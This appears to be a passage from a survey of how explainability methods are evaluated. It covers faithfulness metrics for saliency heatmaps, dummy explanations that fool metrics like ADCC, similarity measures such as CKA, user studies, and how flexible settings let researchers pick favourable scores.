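Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and compared 30 earlier reviews. The reviews use different lists of the properties that a good explanation should have, and several cover only one field, such as cardiology or climate science. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven properties, including fidelity to the model, parsimony, and continuity, which usually means that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Two metrics of "explanation quality" may therefore test unrelated properties.

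### How far the metrics agree

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used 14 metrics to rank 12 kinds of heatmap on 2,000 images from each of two datasets. Nine of the heatmaps came from real methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The other three were dummies that ignore the network: random values, an edge detector, and a bright blob in the centre of every image.

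The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is the share of heatmap pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve kinds of heatmap make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means two metrics disagree on the order of about three pairs. The table shows the pairs of metrics that agreed most on ImageNet.

| Metrics compared | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
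|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration: Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Stability: largest and average change in the heatmap | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Randomisation: new weights and a different class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness: correlation with output drops, two versions | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

The Gini index and entropy are nearly interchangeable, so reporting both adds little. The faithfulness metrics are all meant to measure the same property, but no two of them agreed significantly in all three settings. Metrics of different properties showed no significant agreement on ImageNet, which is consistent with their measuring different things. But with only 12 items to rank, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

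Changing the baseline also reordered the methods. For the deletion test, some pairs of baselines gave rankings with a τ below 0.2, which means that the two rankings put fewer than 60% of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A version of the test that removes square patches instead of ranked pixels was much steadier, with a τ above 0.85 for every pair of baselines. Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating any faithfulness test with several baselines.

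### Explanations that should fail

Stassin and colleagues expected a good faithfulness metric to rank all three dummies near the bottom. No metric did so for every network and dataset. The deletion test, for example, gave the random heatmap a good rank on ResNet-50.

If random values rank well, the score has clearly failed, probably because scattered black pixels make the photograph look unlike the training data. A good rank for the central blob is harder to judge, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The central pixels may therefore affect the output more than those a poor method highlights.

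The dummies also did well on other properties, sometimes because of how they are built. The blob is perfectly stable because it never changes. Random values differ every time, so they pass a test that checks whether the heatmap changes when the network's weights do.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a dummy heatmap that scores well on ADCC, a metric designed to resist such dummies. Average Drop, a popular earlier metric, multiplies the image by the heatmap, so that only highlighted pixels stay visible, and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A heatmap of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. ADCC is meant to prevent this by taking the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus the Average Drop, 1 minus the heatmap's average value, and the heatmap's correlation with a new one computed on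 the masked image.

Now take a heatmap with the value 0.5 at nearly every pixel. It only halves the image's brightness, and most classifiers still recognise the subject. If the Average Drop is 0.1 and the dummy returns the same heatmap for the darker image, then

ADCC = 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.73,

although the heatmap carries no information. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, this dummy's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. ROAD, which compares removing the brightest pixels first with removing the darkest first, gave it a low score. A nearly flat heatmap has no meaningful order, so the two removals have about the same effect. Like the deletion test, though, ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so its score stays the same if the values change but their order doesn't.

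Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the metrics on images where they knew which region determined the label. They placed coloured shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and used the same backgrounds for every class, so that only the shape predicted the label. They then correlated each metric with how closely the heatmaps of ten methods matched the shapes. Average Drop had the lowest correlation of any metric on this dataset and on a second synthetic dataset of birds. Their own metric, ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop, had the highest correlation on the shapes and was level with ROAD on the birds. Some of the shapes were very small and ARCC gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight little, so the choice of images may partly explain its lead.

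*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool for finding reliable metrics when no correct answer is known. It makes controlled changes to the evaluation and records how the scores respond. A metric's scores should hardly change after a minor disturbance but change clearly after a disruptive one. A metric could pass both checks and still measure the wrong property. The neuron-label tests described earlier, which removed or added labels, apply the second check.

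Testing a metric on something that should score high is also useful. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how far directions in a language model lie within a subspace linked to moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions taken from moral content, which should score high, scored 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.56. A low score at that token is therefore no evidence that a direction lies outside the subspace. The example comes from one model, but the check takes little effort and would work for any of the component scores.

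### Agreement that comes from easy cases

Similarity measures such as CKA also usually lack a known answer to check against. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) uses the acoustics of vowels as a partial substitute. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel at a point in a plane, and phoneticians can measure them without a neural network. The paper compares this arrangement of vowels with the arrangement in 27 representations, in 15 languages. Sixteen of the representations came from speech and audio models, audio compressors and simple acoustic features. The other 11 were controls, nine from networks with random weights and two from an image model run at two frame rates.

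The table gives the correlations between the representations' rankings by RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes. Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch.

| Measures compared | All 27 | 16 without controls | 16 without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

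The near-perfect agreement in the first column comes largely from the controls. Half of the 351 possible pairs compare a control with one of the other 16, and any reasonable measure should rank a network with random weights below a trained speech model. The measures agree less on the harder pairs, which are the ones that matter to someone choosing between two trained models.

Decisions that the measures don't specify, such as which vowel categories to include, affected the results more than the choice of measure did. When Khaous and Wisniewski used all 28 English vowel categories, pre-trained models scored 0.055 higher than simple acoustic features. But if two analysts each picked five of those categories at random, their estimates of this gap would differ by 0.146 on average. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six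 strongest by 0.03. Reporting each pre-trained model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the typical lead over the simple features, which have only one layer.

The rankings of the models were more stable than the gaps between them. Rankings of the 27 representations from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.93, although this fell to 0.54 with sets of five. These figures apply to vowels, but any comparison that groups inputs into categories also involves choosing which categories to use.

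### Whether a good score means a helpful explanation

Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation helps the person reading it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 members of the public to judge a classifier's predictions. Each participant saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and answered whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images from the predicted class. About half of the participants saw everyday ImageNet photographs, and half saw photographs of dog breeds. Each answered 30 scored questions and saw only one kind of explanation.

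One group's heatmaps came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture, so they contained no information about the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (pixels that maximise the class score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
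| Heatmap from the separate network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap showed no statistically significant difference, but the similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the similar images or the extremal perturbation heatmaps than with no explanation. The task was hard. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images in the study, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

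Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs, leaving out images altered to fool the classifier and weighting the rest by how common they are. On ImageNet, automatically accepting or rejecting the classifier's labels based on its confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those with heatmaps did better, reaching up to 88.8%. The heatmaps from the separate network were among those that helped, so at least some of the benefit must come from something other than knowing what the classifier used, such as directing people's eyes to the object. A heatmap can help people even if it is unfaithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights words at random.

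The pointing game, IoU, and the share of heatmaps with an IoU above 0.5 all predicted users' accuracy poorly. These overlap scores compare the heatmap with a box around the object, so they are a poor guide to whether it shows the detail someone needs to tell two similar breeds apart. People most need help when the classifier is wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues computed the scores only on correctly classified images. They did not test deletion or insertion.

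In 2022 Julien Colin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 1,150 participants and three practical scenarios. Each heatmap method helped people understand the classifier much more in some scenarios than in others. A single score for a method can't predict this variation, because it doesn't change with the user's task.

### Radiologists with and without heatmaps

A recent medical study seems to link high overlap with better decisions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 lung scan images, first alone and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. With the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with lesions that radiologists had outlined, and a pointing game score of 0.91.

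On 912 images, this is a drop from about 30 errors to about one. But the radiologists always read every image without heatmaps first, and a second look at a familiar scan could be faster and more accurate even without help. The usual remedy is to have half of the readers start with the heatmaps and to wait some weeks before the second reading.

The study also can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the prediction behind it. The classifier was over 99% accurate, so a radiologist who could guess its answer from the heatmap would do well just by agreeing with that answer. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the label and confidence to every group. Comparing against heatmaps from a network not trained to make the diagnosis would show whether the highlighted region has to be faithful to the model to help people.

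The IoU of 0.72 is also hard to interpret. Nady and colleagues report it as a mean over all 912 images, but half of their test images were from people without cancer and should have no lesion to outline. The 912 images also came from only 24 patients, so they are far from independent. Even if the heatmaps did help, a study with one method and one classifier can't show that IoU predicts the benefit. Testing that would require several methods with different IoU scores, each with its own group of readers.

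### Different questions, different rankings

Two metrics can disagree without either being wrong, because they may test answers to different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "why dog?". Most faithfulness metrics test only answers to the first question.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for husky and 0.30 for shih-tzu. Covering the body or the eyes changes these probabilities as follows.

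| Region covered | Husky | Shih-tzu | Fall in husky | Lead over shih-tzu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Eyes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

A heatmap that ranks the body first should do well on a deletion test for "why husky?" because covering the body lowers the husky probability the most. It should do badly on a contrastive test for "why husky and not shih-tzu?" because the eyes matter more for that question, since covering them removes husky's lead over shih-tzu.

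Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for such questions. One removes the highlighted pixels step by step and tracks the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. They adapted existing methods to produce a suitable heatmap for each question and tested them on several networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four metrics ranked the five methods in the same order, so a researcher would have chosen the same method with any of them, even though the questions differ in principle. The ordinary deletion test also ranked that method first, but it swapped second place with third and fourth with fifth.

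### Metric shopping and the case for a common standard

Because there are several valid questions, researchers can pick whichever score makes their method look best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how little researchers would need to change to do this. They scored three methods on handwritten digits with a removal test, in which lower scores are better, and changed only what replaced the removed pixels.

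| Method | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.2 | 19.3 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.9 | 24.9 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation moves from last place to first. Both fillings are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to object to either. Wickstrøm and colleagues list three more settings: how many pixels to remove at a time, how to turn the curve into one number, and how to normalise the attribution values. If each of the four settings had three acceptable options, the researcher could choose among 81 versions of the test. Wickstrøm and colleagues consider overlap scores harder to manipulate because they have at most one setting, but the medical studies show that the choice of one threshold can change which method ranks first.

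Researchers can also favour their own method without meaning to mislead. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the method introduced in *SVD-Fusion CAM* ranked first of ten on the pointing game, at 94.7%, but eighth on IoU, at 26.1%. The paper argues that the fault lies with IoU, because a compact heatmap can't cover objects that fill 44% of the image on average. This explanation is convenient, but the paper also tests it. On objects that fill less than a tenth of the image, the method had the highest IoU of all.

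Elisha and colleagues make a similar argument with less support. IIA, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop, ranked first on their new metrics but only third on CDROP, an existing contrastive metric. They take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's heatmaps look focused. Their technical objections to CDROP may be sound, but a heatmap's appearance is not independent evidence that it is faithful.

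Domeniconi and colleagues likewise evaluate their own method, RefineCAM, with their own metric, ARCC. RefineCAM multiplies heatmaps from several layers, which usually leaves fewer bright pixels. Having fewer bright pixels directly raises the ARCC score, so some of the improvement (for example, from 0.37 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18) may come from smaller heatmaps rather than more faithful ones. Reporting ROAD separately would help settle this.

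In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that the remedy is a set of standard metrics that are hard to manipulate. Without them, results from different papers are difficult to compare, and regulators have no agreed way to check whether an explanation meets legal requirements, such as the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems. But if one metric were used for every purpose, developers could tune their methods to it, and people could still use it to answer only one question. Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this objection, since they also want separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance. A separate standard for each question would keep the contrastive and ordinary tests apart and fix the filling, the threshold and the other settings before anyone sees the results.

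Until such standards exist, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods across many acceptable settings instead of one. In the table above, averaging the two ranks would put plain gradients first with 1.5, ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation with 2 and Kernel SHAP with 2.5. Someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and a method with a good average rank may do badly with the one filling that suits the data. But a researcher who wanted a different method to come first would have to justify changing the whole list of settings, which is harder than quietly replacing noise with blur.
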